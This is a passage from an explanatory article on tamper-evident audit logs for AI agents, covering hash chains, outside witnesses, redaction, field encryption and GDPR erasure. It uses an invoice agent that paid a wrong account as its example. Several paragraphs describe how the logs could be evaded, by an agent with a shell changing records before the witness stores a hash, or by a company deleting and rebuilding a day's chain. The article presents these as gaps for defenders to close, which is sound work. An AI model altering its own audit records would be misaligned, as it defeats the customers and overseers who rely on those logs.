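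Companies should also check the draft's legal claims against the Act. Sharif gives the old starting date of August 2026, places the six-month minimum in Article 12 instead of Article 19, and says Article 12 includes a duty to follow recognized standards, which is not in its text.

### Logs that a customer can check

Some software lets customers check a log that the company runs itself. *halo-record*, Kuan's free Python package, records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. Customers can recompute the chain without a secret key, and the company can give each customer a report that covers only their records.

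The project advertises an "audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". According to its documentation, however, a company that holds its own chain can delete the records of a bad day and rebuild the rest. To prevent this, an outside witness regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash.

Suppose a witness stores these two values at midnight. The invoice agent's 431 records brought the chain from 4,210 records on Monday night to 4,641 on Tuesday night.

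| What happens | Does the witness's copy reveal it? |
|---|---|
| On Wednesday, the company deletes Tuesday's records and rebuilds the chain | Yes, because the new chain does not match the stored values |
| The company does this at 11 pm on Tuesday | No, because the witness has not yet stored Tuesday's values |
| The recorder never made a record of the payment | No |
| The recorder wrote 2291 when the money went to 7746 | No |

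The witness's check can show that no record has disappeared since the witness last stored the values, but it cannot show that the recorder captured everything, so the documentation overstates the check by calling it a test of completeness. Storing the values more often would shorten the gap on Tuesday evening. The company could also send the customer a receipt with the record's number and hash immediately after each payment, which would give the customer its own evidence. The customer needs the bank's list of payments to find any that never entered the log.

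*halo-record* also normally runs inside the agent's program. It is meant to protect customers from the company, and gives little protection against an agent with a shell, because the agent might change a record before the witness stores the next hash. However, the package can import logs from a gateway. If the invoice agent's payment gateway supplied the records, neither the agent nor its harness would write them. Each record has a tag for its source, so a customer could tell which records came from the gateway.

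The witness must also be independent, because one run by the company proves nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness. If the companies under scrutiny pay for it, its operator will have a reason to keep them happy, as auditors do with the companies that pay them. Customers can reduce this risk by choosing the witness themselves or asking for more than one.

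Kuan told Zorz that companies adopt the package "because it closes deals", since customers increasingly ask for proof of what an agent did with their data. He also said most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. Commercial pressure may well lead companies to adopt such logs sooner than the AI Act does, but that pressure helps only customers who know to ask who runs the witness.

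### The risks of a full log

A full log of the invoice agent would gather sensitive data that the company otherwise keeps in separate systems, so a thief could steal it from the log alone. The log might also include a password printed by a shell command. Retention locks make this worse, because a password or private email that reaches locked storage by mistake stays there for years.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that registering only a hash, without the content, still reveals that something happened and when. If several companies receive the same run number, they can combine their records to follow one person's activity. The draft therefore suggests using a different run number for each service, or encrypting the number so that only the auditor can read it.

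These are good reasons to limit what the company stores and who can read it, but not to stop recording actions. Without the emails, an investigator could not tell whether 7746 came from a fraudster or from the model. *halo-record* stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments, which protects suppliers but might also remove the account number that a customer needs. Its redaction looks for common patterns, so it can miss a password in an unusual format. If a password reaches the log, the company should change the password at once, since the record may be impossible to delete.

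A better compromise is to treat each kind of content differently. The periods below are examples:

| Content | Where the company keeps it | Who can read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, tool, amount and outcome | The locked log | The logging team and the auditor | Seven years |
| Payee's account number | The locked log, encrypted | Payment investigators and the auditor | Seven years, or until the company destroys the key |
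| Emails and the model's reasoning | A separate store, with a hash in the locked log | Investigators, once a second person approves | One year |
| Passwords and keys | Nowhere, because the recorder removes them | Nobody | Not kept |

Emails are kept for a shorter period, so if a customer discovers the fraud after 18 months, the log will still show where the money went but not what persuaded the agent to send it. The company should also log every search of these records, because an employee could otherwise browse colleagues' mail unnoticed.

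Encrypting single fields lets the recorder write information that it cannot read back. It relies on a pair of keys: anyone with the public key can encrypt, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. For each account number, the recorder would do the following:

1. It creates a random key and encrypts the account number with it.
2. It encrypts the random key with the investigators' public key.
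3. It stores both results in the record and erases the random key from its memory.

An agent that took over the recorder could then read account numbers in new payments but not in old ones. The amounts and times would stay readable, so the logging team could look for unusual payments without seeing anyone's bank details. The company can let the auditor read the account numbers too by encrypting the random key a second time, with the auditor's public key.

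### Deleting personal data from a locked or chained log

Suppose a supplier, a self-employed illustrator, asks the company to erase their bank details and emails. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The company may have to keep the payment record for its tax accounts, but it has less reason to keep the emails. It should decide which data it needs to keep before it chooses a retention lock, because a lock prevents deletion even when the request is valid.

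For the emails, the company can delete the text from the separate store and leave the hash in the log. The hash chain remains valid because the log itself has not changed. Because a plain hash may not hide short or predictable content, the recorder should hash the content *m* together with a random value *r*:

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

The log contains only *c*, and the company stores *r* with the content. While both exist, an investigator can check that nobody has changed the content. Once the company has deleted both, anyone testing a guess at the content also has to guess *r*. If *r* has 128 bits, a computer that tries ten million values a second would need about a trillion trillion years to try them all.

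For the encrypted account number, the company can destroy the key instead of the record. To do this, it must protect all of a supplier's fields with a key used only for that supplier, and keep the key outside the locked storage. Once the company destroys the key and every backup of it, and the auditor destroys any copy it holds, those fields become unreadable throughout the log. The chain stays valid if the recorder computed it from the encrypted text. Whether this counts as erasure is a legal question, so the company should get legal advice before relying on it.

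Another solution, from Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, is to replace a record the company has to delete with a tombstone. The tombstone includes the original record's hash, which checking software accepts in place of the missing content, so the chain stays valid. The company cannot use a tombstone to insert a false account number. But the tombstone keeps the original signature, which doesn't match the new content, so the software needs an exception for that too. Tombstones also don't work in locked storage, where nobody can replace the original record.

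Any method of deletion can destroy evidence. A company that wanted to hide the payment to 7746 could delete the email that caused it and claim that somebody had requested the deletion. Sharif's tombstone gives a reason for the deletion, but nothing in the record proves that the reason is true. The company should therefore require two people to approve each deletion, add a new entry with the number of the request, and tell the auditor, who can ask to see the request itself. If a customer has already disputed the payment, the company should keep the email until the dispute is over.
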